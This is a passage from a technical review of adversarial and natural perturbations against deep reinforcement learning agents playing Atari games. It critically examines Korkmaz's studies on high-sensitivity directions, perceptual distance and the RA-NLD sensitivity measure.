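A policy has no correct labels to learn from, so a useful feature is one that helps it estimate which action will earn the most reward. Simulated games could easily contain useful features that are fragile, because the emulator draws a given position the same way every time. For instance, shrinking Pong's screen to 84 by 84 pixels blends neighbouring pixels, which could leave a grey fringe around the ball. A network might learn to use the fringe because its shade varies with the ball's exact position.

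Suppose "up" scores 1.0 higher than "down", with 0.4 of that lead coming from the ball's visible position and 0.6 from the fringe. An attacker who reverses the fringe changes the lead to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the paddle moves the wrong way. A tilt that erases the fringe leaves a lead of 0.4, so the agent still chooses "up". If the tilt instead scrambles the fringe so that it adds +0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability, the agent errs in half of those frames. Attacks and tilts can therefore do different amounts of damage under this theory. The theory also implies that a policy using only the visible position would withstand all three changes, and that adversarial training helps against a tilt only if it stops the policy from relying on the cues that the tilt disturbs.

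The closest test of this shared cause is in medical imaging. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Classifiers trained only on non-robust features scored well above chance on ordinary test images. On tissue slides, for example, they scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. When the test images were altered by blur, noise, contrast changes or compression, these classifiers mostly fell to just above chance.

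Mouton and colleagues also compared standard and adversarially trained classifiers. Standard training scored higher on unaltered retinal scans (82.9% to 72.6%), but adversarial training scored higher on altered scans (60.9% to 27.7%) and on three of the other four sets. This is what the theory predicts. However, blur, noise and compression mainly affect fine detail, which small attacks also exploit, so the result may not hold for a tilt. Adversarial training could also help for reasons unrelated to non-robust features.

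Other evidence from classifiers makes it doubtful that fragile features belong to the data alone. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unaltered photographs that a standard network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. For convolutional networks, about 4 to 5% of the 50,000 test images qualified. Removing fine detail corrected the standard network on 31.8% of these, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors, although almost any change will fix some images in a set made up of errors. The sets of images that different architectures failed on typically overlapped by less than 15%. Transplanting the fine detail into other photographs carried the wrong answer along in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from the set and brought in a similar number of new ones, so a small natural change can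 create failures of this kind as well as cure them.

### High-sensitivity directions

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for fragile features in Atari games (MDP stands for Markov decision process). Since a changed action may do no harm, the study defines sensitivity by lost reward. Let $R$ be the total reward in an episode. A vector $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some $\epsilon > 0$,

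$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{agent sees } s_t + \epsilon v] \ll \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{agent sees } s_t],$$

while a random vector $r$ of the same length has almost no effect:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{agent sees } s_t + \epsilon r] \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{agent sees } s_t].$$

The random vector is the control. Any policy fails if the disturbance is large enough, so a loss of reward shows that the policy is particularly sensitive to a direction only if a random vector of the same length does no harm.

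Korkmaz proves that high-sensitivity directions arise in a linear policy, which gives each action $a$ a weight vector $w_a$ and takes the action with the largest weighted sum of pixels, $\langle w_a, s\rangle$. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and don't overlap too much, and that the best action's lead over the others is neither tiny nor huge. If taking some action $b$ loses the reward in many important states, then $w_b$ is a high-sensitivity direction.

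Suppose the weight vectors for "up" and "down" have length 1 and are at right angles. In some state, the sum is 3 for "up" and 2 for "down", and only "up" wins the point. Adding $2w_{\text{down}}$ to the frame raises the sum for "down" to 4 and leaves "up" at 3, so the agent goes down. With Pong's 28,224 inputs, a random step of length 2 typically changes each sum by only $2/\sqrt{28{,}224} \approx 0.012$ and the lead by about 0.017. A random step would need a length of roughly 119 to close the gap, while a step along $w_{\text{down}}$ needs a length of 1.

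The same step also works in every other state where "up" leads by less than 2, because a linear policy's weights don't depend on the state. The direction therefore works across states whether or not it is a faint or meaningless pattern. For example, $w_{\text{down}}$ could be a picture of a ball low on the screen. In the 2024 paper, Korkmaz interprets the shared directions in deep policies as a sign of approximately linear structure.

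### One direction applied elsewhere

In the experiments, Korkmaz used either the Carlini-Wagner attack or an elastic-net attack to compute a direction from a single frame. The elastic-net attack also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. Korkmaz scaled every direction to a fixed $\ell_2$ length at which Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm.

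The agents were double DQNs, and each result averages ten episodes. In the baseline, the attacker computed a new direction for every frame. In the transfer tests, the attacker took one direction from a random frame and added it to every frame of another episode, in either the same game or a different one. The table gives the impact on each agent, with the lowest score set to that of an agent that always picks the worst action. In each pair, the elastic-net figure comes first and the Carlini-Wagner figure second.

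| Game | Gaussian noise | New direction each frame | One direction, same game | One direction, different game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 / 0.694 | 0.764 / 0.118 | 0.496 / 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 / 0.876 | 0.961 / 0.649 | 0.816 / 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 / 0.038 | 0.612 / 0.019 | 0.910 / 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 / 0.646 | 0.980 / 0.956 | 0.993 / 0.036 |
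| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 / 0.334 | 0.517 / 0.228 | 0.312 / 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.946 / 0.966 |

A single direction from the elastic-net attack did far more damage than noise in all six games, even when it came from a different game. The Carlini-Wagner directions transferred much less reliably. When they came from a different game, they did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. In JamesBond they failed even when they came from the same game, with an impact of 0.019.

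Part of the difference may come from the control. Gaussian noise spreads over all 28,224 inputs, while an elastic-net perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ length can be concentrated on a few. If the length is 0.66, noise changes each input by about 0.004 of the brightness range, while a perturbation spread evenly over ten inputs changes each by 0.21. A handful of bright dots might disrupt a policy even if they were placed at random. Shuffling the perturbation's values to random pixels would be a fairer control, because it would keep the dots and change only their arrangement.

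Oddly, in JamesBond a fixed elastic-net direction (0.612) did much more harm than a new one for every frame (0.098). Korkmaz found that the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The new directions caused different wrong actions, which did less harm. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position where almost any other action would have freed it. Lost reward therefore depends on how harmful a repeated mistake is in a particular game, as well as on how sensitive the policy is.

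Korkmaz takes the consistent shifts as evidence that the directions are features the policy uses to choose particular actions. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changed decisions went to a single action. In RoadRunner, 27.9% went to the two of 18 available actions that move the player directly left. The pattern fits the theory, but the linear policy above shows the same behaviour for any $w_{\text{down}}$.

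Korkmaz also took directions from agents with standard training and applied them to agents trained with the penalty from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. When the directions came from the same game, their impact was 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong, against at most 0.061 for noise. Directions from a different game had impacts of 0.546, 0.241 and 0.659. These results do not necessarily contradict the certificates for such agents, which cover changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Korkmaz set the length of the perturbation by the effect of noise, so individual pixels may have changed by much more. The results suggest, however, that the penalty leaves some sensitivities of standard agents in place.

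### What transfer can show

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because two networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. They also found that architectures that learned more from the mislabelled images were more vulnerable to perturbations computed for the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them. Korkmaz concludes that the shared directions are part of the learning environment and do not depend on the algorithm or architecture.

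The transfer between different games supports this view less than it first appears to. There is no obvious reason for a pattern that predicts good moves in Pong to do so in RoadRunner. If the games shared fragile patterns because they look alike, one would expect more transfer between similar-looking games, but Korkmaz reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post on the study, that perceptual similarity and transferred damage were uncorrelated. The policies do share a type of network and a way of preparing the frames, and some perturbations may produce large responses in any network of that type, whatever the game.

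Korkmaz tested other versions of the agent in Pong, and the impact was at least 0.966 in all of them. However, these were all double DQNs. Of the changes tested, prioritised replay affects only which past experiences the agent trains on, and the duelling design changes how the network computes action values from its visual features. Pong is also the game where almost any successful attack drives the score to the minimum. A stronger test would use a quite different network or different preprocessing. It would also help to apply the directions to untrained networks, since any response there couldn't come from learned features.

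Transfer between algorithms in the same game is better evidence, because the environment is the clearest thing the policies share. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations also transferred between Atari agents trained with different algorithms, including DQN and two that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) reports that over 70% of perturbations computed for one Q-network also affected a second. But the two networks had similar architectures and learned from the same stored experience, so we can't tell whether the transfer came from the environment or from these other similarities.

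Policies trained in the same environment aren't always vulnerable to the same adversarial states, however. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A policy trained with the algorithm A2C was vulnerable to 98% and 97% of the adversarial states found for policies trained with two other algorithms, PPO and TRPO. The PPO policy was vulnerable to only 13% of those found for A2C and 23% of those found for TRPO. These figures should be more even if the fragile features belonged entirely to the environment, so the algorithm seems to affect which fragile features a policy learns.

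Korkmaz's study also does not include an equivalent of the relabelling experiment. One could perturb frames until a trained policy chose a different action, label each frame with that action, and train a new policy to imitate the labels. If the new policy then played well on ordinary frames, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that are useful in the game. Transfer is weaker evidence for such patterns because it shows only that two policies are sensitive to the same direction.

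Above all, every direction in the 2022 study came from an attack, so the results don't show that natural changes move frames along the same directions. A tilt might barely move a frame along these directions and still do damage because it is so large. In the linear example, a step with no special alignment flips the decision once its length reaches about 119. Measuring sensitive directions on naturally changed frames, as Korkmaz did in 2024, tests for a shared cause more directly.

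## The view that natural change is a separate weakness

In the 2023 paper that reported both Pong failures, Korkmaz argues that a trained Atari agent has many sensitive directions and that an attack method finds only some of them. On this view, tilting or brightening the picture reveals others and requires no access to the network. A policy could then learn to withstand every small attack and still fail on a tilted screen.

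### With and without access to the policy

Korkmaz gives two definitions of a sensitive direction. Both concern a function that takes a frame and returns a change to add to it. In the first definition, the function $\xi(s,\pi)$ may use the policy $\pi$. It is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-high-sensitivity direction function if the changed frame always looks similar to the original,

$$\mathcal{P}(s,\, s+\xi(s,\pi)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s,$$

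and the agent loses much of its expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \text{agent sees } s_t+\xi(s_t,\pi)\Big] < \delta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \text{agent sees } s_t\Big].$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the perceptual distance. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the definition requires that the agent keep less than a tenth of its usual return. An attack meets this definition because the attacker differentiates the policy's own network.

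In the second definition, the function $\xi(s)$, which Korkmaz calls "fixed", may not use any information about the policy and must meet both conditions for every policy in some set $\Pi$. Rotating the screen by 3 degrees is a candidate, since the same rotation applies whichever agent is playing. The pixels that change still differ from frame to frame because they depend on where the ball and paddles are. A "direction" is therefore a looser notion here than in Korkmaz's 2022 study, where the attacker added the same vector to every frame.

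The 2023 definition also drops the random-vector control and limits only the perceptual distance. Natural changes can be much larger than attacks. Making a black screen 20 levels brighter (out of 255) moves the 28,224 inputs by an $\ell_2$ length of about 13, while an attack that changes every pixel by one level has a length of 0.66. A change could therefore count as a sensitive direction simply because it is large, as long as the perceptual metric rates the two frames as similar, so the definition depends heavily on the quality of that metric.

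### Six natural changes

Korkmaz tested six changes, each with one setting per game:

- **Brightness and contrast.** Each pixel $s(i,j)$ becomes $\alpha\, s(i,j) + \beta$, where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness.
- **Blur.** A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the $k \times k$ pixels around it, with $k$ equal to 3 or 5.
- **Rotation.** The picture turns about its centre by between 1.4 and 5 degrees.
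- **Shift.** The picture moves by at most two pixels horizontally and two vertically.
- **Perspective.** The corners of the picture move slightly, as if the camera were viewing the screen at an angle. The size of the change is the largest distance that any corner moves, from 1 to 3.
- **Compression.** The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns. Discarding the finest patterns leaves visible block edges and faint ripples.

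All six natural changes are quick to apply. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 0.02 seconds per frame for standard ten-step attacks and practically no time for the natural changes.

### Perceptual distance

The metric is LPIPS, from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the internal activations:

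$$\mathcal{P}(s,\hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left( z^l_{hw}(s) - z^l_{hw}(\hat s) \right) \right\|_2^2.$$

The vector $z^l_{hw}$ contains the network's activations at position $(h,w)$ in layer $l$, one per channel, scaled to a standard length. The weights $w_l$ make some channels count for more than others. The metric averages the squared differences over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions of each layer and adds up the layers, so identical images have a distance of 0.

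The weights come from human judgments. People looked at a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, then chose the version closer to the original. The full dataset has 484,000 judgments. Its distortions include contrast, blur, shifts, perspective changes and JPEG compression, so they cover most of the changes Korkmaz used. The dataset includes several kinds of random noise, but no perturbations computed to fool a network.

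### Damage and distance in five games

Korkmaz applied the changes and the Carlini-Wagner attack to agents trained with a standard method (double DQN with prioritised replay) and ran each test ten times. The table lists the impact, followed by the average perceptual distance from the original frames.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.982 / 0.066 | 0.451 / 0.262 | 0.995 / 0.613 | 0.928 / 0.271 | 0.567 / 0.134 |
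| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.031 | 0.913 / 0.011 | 1.000 / 0.219 | 0.951 / 0.215 | 0.663 / 0.105 |
| Blur | 0.979 / 0.167 | 0.635 / 0.071 | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.946 / 0.144 | 0.589 / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.052 | 0.635 / 0.028 | 0.990 / 0.102 | 0.942 / 0.042 | 0.581 / 0.102 |
| Shift | 0.985 / 0.049 | 0.865 / 0.065 | 1.000 / 0.246 | 0.935 / 0.095 | 0.623 / 0.117 |
| Compression | 0.980 / 0.024 | 0.884 / 0.133 | 0.962 / 0.251 | 0.803 / 0.225 | 0.578 / 0.159 |
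| Perspective | 0.998 / 0.040 | 0.865 / 0.012 | 0.996 / 0.014 | 0.968 / 0.042 | 0.624 / 0.044 |

In 22 of the 30 comparisons, the natural change did more damage than the attack, and at a smaller perceptual distance. Shifts and perspective changes did so in every game. In Pong, the perspective change did about as much damage as the attack at less than a fortieth of the distance.

There are exceptions. Blur in BankHeist, and both blur and compression in TimePilot, lie further from the original than the attack does. In Riverraid, the agent scored 2,589 points under compression, more than twice the 1,168 it scored under attack.

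The TimePilot entry for rotation looks like a mistake. The other results for that game imply an undisturbed score of about 9,440, so the reported score of 3,150 should give an impact of about 0.67, not 0.581. The entry's distance is also identical to Pong's, including the margin of error. Correcting the entry would probably help Korkmaz's case slightly, if anything.

The damage figures are weak evidence of which change is worse in BankHeist, Pong and Riverraid, because the attack alone removed over 90% of the score in those games. In BankHeist, the difference between 0.982 and 0.998 is 14 points out of roughly 850. The figures have more room to differ in TimePilot, but its scores vary a lot between runs. The average score was 4,090 under attack (standard error 348) and 3,180 with altered brightness and contrast (standard error 711), so chance could explain the gap.

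JamesBond is the clearest case. The agent's score fell from about 520 to 285 (standard error 25) under attack and to 45 (standard error 7) with altered brightness and contrast, even though the perceptual metric rated the altered frames as much closer to the originals than the attacked ones.

Sun and colleagues repeated four of the natural changes on their own standard DQN agents. In Pong, a 1-degree rotation lowered the score from 21 to −20, while a one-pixel shift, blur, and altered brightness and contrast each lowered it to −21. These rotation and shift settings are milder than Korkmaz's, so the Pong result seems reliable. They also tested Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, which Korkmaz's comparison did not include. The score there fell from 34.1 to between 18 and 26.6, a loss of 22% to 47%, which is substantial but much smaller than in Pong.

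### Frequency bands

If attacks and natural changes alter different aspects of a frame, this should show up in its frequency spectrum. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Broad light and dark areas correspond to low frequencies, while sharp edges and speckle correspond to high ones. For an altered frame $\hat s$ of $I \times J$ pixels, Korkmaz computes

$$\mathcal{F}(u,v) = \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} \hat s(i,j)\, e^{-2\pi \sqrt{-1}\,(ui/I + vj/J)}, \qquad \mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max(u,v)=f} |\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2.$$

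$|\mathcal{F}(u,v)|$ is the strength of a wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ across it, and $\mathcal{E}(f)$ is the total energy of the waves for which the larger of $u$ and $v$ is $f$.

In Riverraid, the Carlini-Wagner attack adds energy at high frequencies, and compression reduces energy at those frequencies. Changing brightness and contrast or perspective lowers energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz concludes that natural changes cover a broader part of the spectrum than attacks, and suggests that a policy trained only against high-frequency perturbations may become more vulnerable in other bands.

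The high-frequency pattern also depends on how the policy was trained. Korkmaz (2021) found in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* that the smallest successful perturbations against adversarially trained policies are concentrated at lower frequencies than those against standard ones.

The spectra are fairly weak evidence that the weaknesses are separate. The energy measure doesn't depend on where each wave's peaks lie, so some of the most damaging changes barely affect it. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel and the column that leaves one edge re-enters at the other, every wave keeps exactly the same strength and $\mathcal{E}(f)$ doesn't change. A real shift fills the edge in some other way, which changes the energy only slightly, yet a one-pixel shift made Sun's Pong agent lose every point.

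The spectrum also describes the image, not how the policy uses it, so changes in different frequency bands could disrupt the same feature. For example, an agent might track Pong's ball by the contrast at its edge. An attacker could hide that edge with fine speckle, and a large drop in overall contrast could make it too faint to detect.

### How mild the changes are

Korkmaz describes the natural changes as imperceptible. For brightness and contrast, this is easy to check from the settings. The table shows how these settings change a black, a mid-grey and a white pixel, assuming that values are clipped to the range 0 to 255.

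| Game | Contrast $\alpha$, brightness $\beta$ | Black (0) | Mid-grey (128) | White (255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1.2, +40 | 40 | 194 | 255 |
| JamesBond | 0.9, +20 | 20 | 135 | 250 |
| Pong | 1.7, +40 | 40 | 255 | 255 |
| Riverraid | 2.4, −275 | 0 | 32 | 255 |
| TimePilot | 2.4, −260 | 0 | 47 | 255 |

In Riverraid, every pixel darker than 115 becomes black and every pixel brighter than 220 becomes white, so objects that differ only within one of those ranges merge. In Pong, every pixel brighter than 126 becomes white. A person would notice these changes immediately. The JamesBond setting is much milder, since no pixel changes by more than 20 levels, yet it most clearly does more harm than the attack. This is good evidence that a modest natural change can be more harmful than an attack, at least in one game.

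Blur in Pong raises a different problem, because it could erase the ball. A 3-by-3 median filter erases any object that fills fewer than five of the nine pixels in its window. Pong's ball covers only about two pixels once the screen is shrunk to 84 by 84, so a filter applied at that size would remove it. No player could do well without seeing the ball, so the agent's failure would not be evidence about fragile features. The perceptual distance would still be small, because the metric averages over the whole picture and the ball is a tiny part of it. In the re-test, however, Sun and colleagues added a denoiser trained only on ordinary frames, and the agent scored 20 on blurred ones, so their blur must have left enough information to locate the ball.

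People also notice small shifts more often than the word "imperceptible" suggests. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2022) showed people pairs of 256-by-256 photographs side by side and asked whether they were the same. People answered "same" for 93.3% of pairs with no shift, 80.7% with a one-pixel shift, and 34.7% with a three-pixel shift. Relative to image width, a one-pixel shift on an 84-pixel frame is about as large as a three-pixel shift on those photographs. Sun and colleagues likewise judge that people can easily see Korkmaz's larger changes in Pong, a 3-degree rotation and a shift of up to two pixels, although they didn't run a study with viewers.

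The choice of settings also affects whether a change counts as independent of the policy. Like the rotation angles, the contrast and brightness settings vary so much between games that Korkmaz probably chose them by trial and error. Adjusting them to the agent's scores uses information about the policy, which the second definition rules out. A stricter test would fix the settings in advance, or draw them at random within a given perceptual distance, and count how often they cause a collapse. This would also give the first real estimate of how common damaging natural changes are, whereas six hand-picked changes with adjusted settings show only that they exist.

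Korkmaz's summaries differ on this point. The 2024 paper *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that natural changes can do more damage than equally imperceptible attacks. The summary page for the 2023 paper says that standard reinforcement learning "is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations", which is hard to reconcile with a table in which standard agents lose most of their score in every game. The two statements are compatible only if robustness depends on the setting. To some extent it does, because the 2023 paper also reports that brightness increases of up to 20 levels had a negligible effect on a standard agent.

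### Whether the metric suits Atari frames

Another problem with comparing distances is that the weights in LPIPS come from photographs, while Atari frames are mostly flat areas of a single shade. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 image and video metrics against known limits of human vision. One score was higher the more closely a metric matched people's ability to detect a faint pattern. On a plain background, two versions of LPIPS scored 0.393 and 0.291, while the best metric scored 0.89. The best metric had an advantage because it builds in the same model of human vision that supplied the reference data. When the background had a pattern of its own, the LPIPS versions scored between 0.616 and 0.903. Pong's background is plain, so LPIPS could misjudge how visible a faint perturbation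 is there.

The direction of the error is also unclear. Attack perturbations are computed to exploit a neural network's responses, and LPIPS is itself based on a neural network. Perturbations often transfer between networks, so an attack might change LPIPS's activations more than its visibility to people would justify. LPIPS would then overstate the distance between the attacked frame and the original. It could also understate that distance, and nobody has compared LPIPS with human judgments on attacked Atari frames.

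The attack that Korkmaz chose may matter even more. Sun and colleagues measured LPIPS in Freeway and found distances of about 0.002 to 0.003 for three attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255. The natural changes were at least 13 times further from the original:

| Change in Freeway | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|
| Attacks of size 1/255 | 0.0018 to 0.0027 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 0.035 |
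| Brightness and contrast | 0.046 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.074 |
| Blur | 0.354 |

This reverses Korkmaz's ranking. Attacks of this size can also do as much damage as possible, as they did to Zhang and colleagues' standard Pong agent, which was also a double DQN with prioritised replay. Sun and colleagues got the same result for a Pong agent trained with PPO. The distances come from Freeway and the damage from Pong, so together they are not a conclusive refutation. Still, a distance of 0.613 for the attack in Pong is surprisingly high for a method that searches for the smallest perturbation. Either the search stopped well before finding the smallest one, or LPIPS behaves very differently in the two games.

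The claim that natural changes do more damage while looking more similar therefore holds for the particular attack that Korkmaz ran, as measured by LPIPS, but probably not for the strongest small attacks. Despite these objections, changes that nobody computed from the network can still ruin an agent's play, and some of them, such as a one-pixel shift, are small by everyday standards. Image classifiers have the same problem. Ghildyal and Liu cite a study by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's top answer for 30% of 1,000 test images.

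### What the damage implies about features

Even a perfect comparison of distances wouldn't show that attacks and natural changes act on different features, because the scores could be the same whether the policy loses one shared feature or two separate ones.

In JamesBond, the natural change may have done much more damage because it kept causing the same mistake, rather than because the policy has a separate weakness. The Carlini-Wagner attack starts afresh at every frame and ignores how much harm the changed action does, so it can cause a different mistake each time. In Korkmaz's 2022 study, such varied mistakes did much less harm in JamesBond than one fixed elastic-net direction. A brightness change, like that direction, stays the same throughout the episode. Recording which actions the agent takes on the altered frames would test this explanation.

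Sun and colleagues tested a repair that gives some evidence for a common cause, at least in Pong. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and it uses recent frames to reconstruct the current one. They trained it only on ordinary frames. With it, a Pong agent facing the natural changes scored between 14.6 and 20, and a PPO agent under a 1/255 attack scored 20.8. Pulling unusual frames back towards familiar ones thus fixed most of both problems. This would make sense if both failures came from frames unlike those in training, but it doesn't identify the features involved, since restoring the whole picture restores every feature in it. In Freeway, the denoiser brought the score on blurred frames nearly back to normal, at 33.2, but raised the score on rotated frames only from 26.6 to 27.6.

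The view that natural change is a separate weakness also leads to a prediction that these experiments did not test. If tilting the screen exposes sensitivities that attacks miss, the directions in which the policy is most sensitive should differ between ordinary and tilted frames, whereas they should largely coincide if both failures depend on the same features.

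## How to measure which directions a policy is sensitive to

Testing that prediction requires a direction that summarises a policy's sensitivity over a whole run, and a score for how well the directions from two runs agree. Korkmaz introduced both in the 2024 paper as part of a method called RA-NLD (Robustness Analysis via Non-Lipschitz Directions). A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition for some large multiple, so "non-Lipschitz" is used loosely here for directions in which the output changes unusually fast.

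### From single frames to one direction

For a single frame $s$, Korkmaz defines the sensitive direction as the unit vector $w$ that maximises

$$\max_a Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*(s)), \qquad \hat s = s + \epsilon w.$$

This gap stays at zero until the decision changes, so RA-NLD replaces it with the cross-entropy loss $J$ from the attacks on policies. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the trained policy and record the frames $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that it meets. Korkmaz used ten episodes.
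2. At each frame, find the greedy action and compute the gradient $g_i$ of the cross-entropy between that action and the softmax policy (with $T = 1$).
3. Form the outer product $g_i g_i^\top$, a square table whose entry $(j,k)$ is the product of the derivatives for pixels $j$ and $k$, and average these tables over the run: $\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$.
4. Take the eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}(S)$ with the largest eigenvalue. This is the principal sensitive direction, $\mathcal{G}_S$.
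5. Arrange its entries in the shape of the screen and draw them as an image.

With Pong's 28,224 inputs, the table has almost 800 million entries, but we can find the eigenvector without building it. If the gradients are the columns of a matrix, the eigenvector is that matrix's leading left singular vector. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) describes this shortcut for the same table in engineering models.

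### Why the top eigenvector is the answer

Korkmaz defines the principal sensitive direction as the solution of a maximisation:

$$\mathcal{G}_S = \arg\max_{\|z\|_2 = 1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \langle z, g_i\rangle^2.$$

The inner product $\langle z, g_i\rangle$ is the rate at which the loss rises when frame $i$ moves along $z$. Squaring it keeps gradients that point in opposite directions from cancelling in the average. Since $\langle z, g_i\rangle^2 = z^\top g_i g_i^\top z$, the average of the squares equals $z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z$.

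The matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Any unit vector is a combination $z = \sum_j c_j u_j$ with $\sum_j c_j^2 = 1$, and substituting it gives

$$z^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, z = \sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2 \le \lambda_1.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest, and it reaches the largest when $z = u_1$.

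The vector $-u_1$ is an equally good solution, because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. On ordinary Pong frames, Korkmaz's image highlights the strip where the agent's paddle moves, with positive values in the centre and negative values along the boundary. On compressed frames, the same strip appears with the signs reversed, but this reversal has no meaning.

Constantine and Gleich call the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors the active subspace. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the function along its eigenvector. RA-NLD fits this framework exactly. The greedy action stays the same close to a given frame, so $J$ equals $-\log \max_a \pi(x,a)$ there, which measures the policy's uncertainty about its most probable action. RA-NLD finds the directions along which this uncertainty changes fastest, averaged over the frames the policy visits.

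RA-NLD doesn't weight those frames equally. With two actions, the gradient is proportional to the softmax probability of the worse one, which is 0.475 in a frame where the best action leads by 0.1 and 0.047 in a frame where it leads by 3. After squaring, the first frame counts about 100 times as much, if the action values are otherwise equally sensitive to the pixels. RA-NLD therefore gives most weight to frames where the agent estimates that a wrong choice would lower its return only slightly. Some of the sensitivity may also not affect play at all. In RoadRunner, for example, a shift in preference between the two actions that move the player directly left raises the loss without changing the game. Scaling every gradient to length 1 before averaging would fix the unequal weighting, but it would still count sensitivity that doesn't affect play.

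### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of frames $S$ and $S'$, Korkmaz takes the principal sensitive direction of $S'$ and measures how much sensitivity it captures in $S$, relative to the best possible direction:

$$\Lambda(S', S) = \frac{v^\top \mathcal{L}(S)\, v}{\lambda_1}, \qquad v = \mathcal{G}_{S'},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{L}(S)$. This feature correlation quotient always lies between 0 and 1. The denominator is the maximum of $z^\top \mathcal{L}(S) z$ over all unit vectors, and $v$ is a unit vector, so the numerator can't be larger. The numerator is also an average of squares, so it can't be negative. (The quotient is undefined if every gradient in $S$ is zero.)

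A screen with two pixels is enough to show how it behaves. Suppose a run has two frames, with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The average of the outer products is

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal sensitive direction is the first pixel alone, with eigenvalue 4. If the direction from another run lies at an angle $\theta$ to it, then

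$$\Lambda = \frac{4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta}{4}.$$

At 60 degrees this is $(4 \times 0.25 + 0.75)/4 = 0.4375$. At 90 degrees it is 0.25 rather than 0, because the policy is also somewhat sensitive to the second pixel.

The score for a given angle depends on the gap between the eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues of $\mathcal{L}(S)$ | Quotient at 60 degrees | Quotient at 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
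| 4 and 1 | 0.4375 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 0.04 | 0.2575 | 0.01 |

When the eigenvalues are equal, the function is equally sensitive in every direction. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) gives the example of the squared distance from the centre of a cube. A quotient near 1 can therefore mean that two directions agree, or that the policy is about equally sensitive in many directions. Reporting the leading eigenvalues alongside the quotient would distinguish these cases.

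A low score can be judged against that of a random direction, which is on average the mean eigenvalue divided by the largest. If the top direction in Pong accounted for a tenth of the total sensitivity, a random direction would score about $10/28{,}224$, or 0.0004. A score of 0.1 would then be a weak match but still far above chance.

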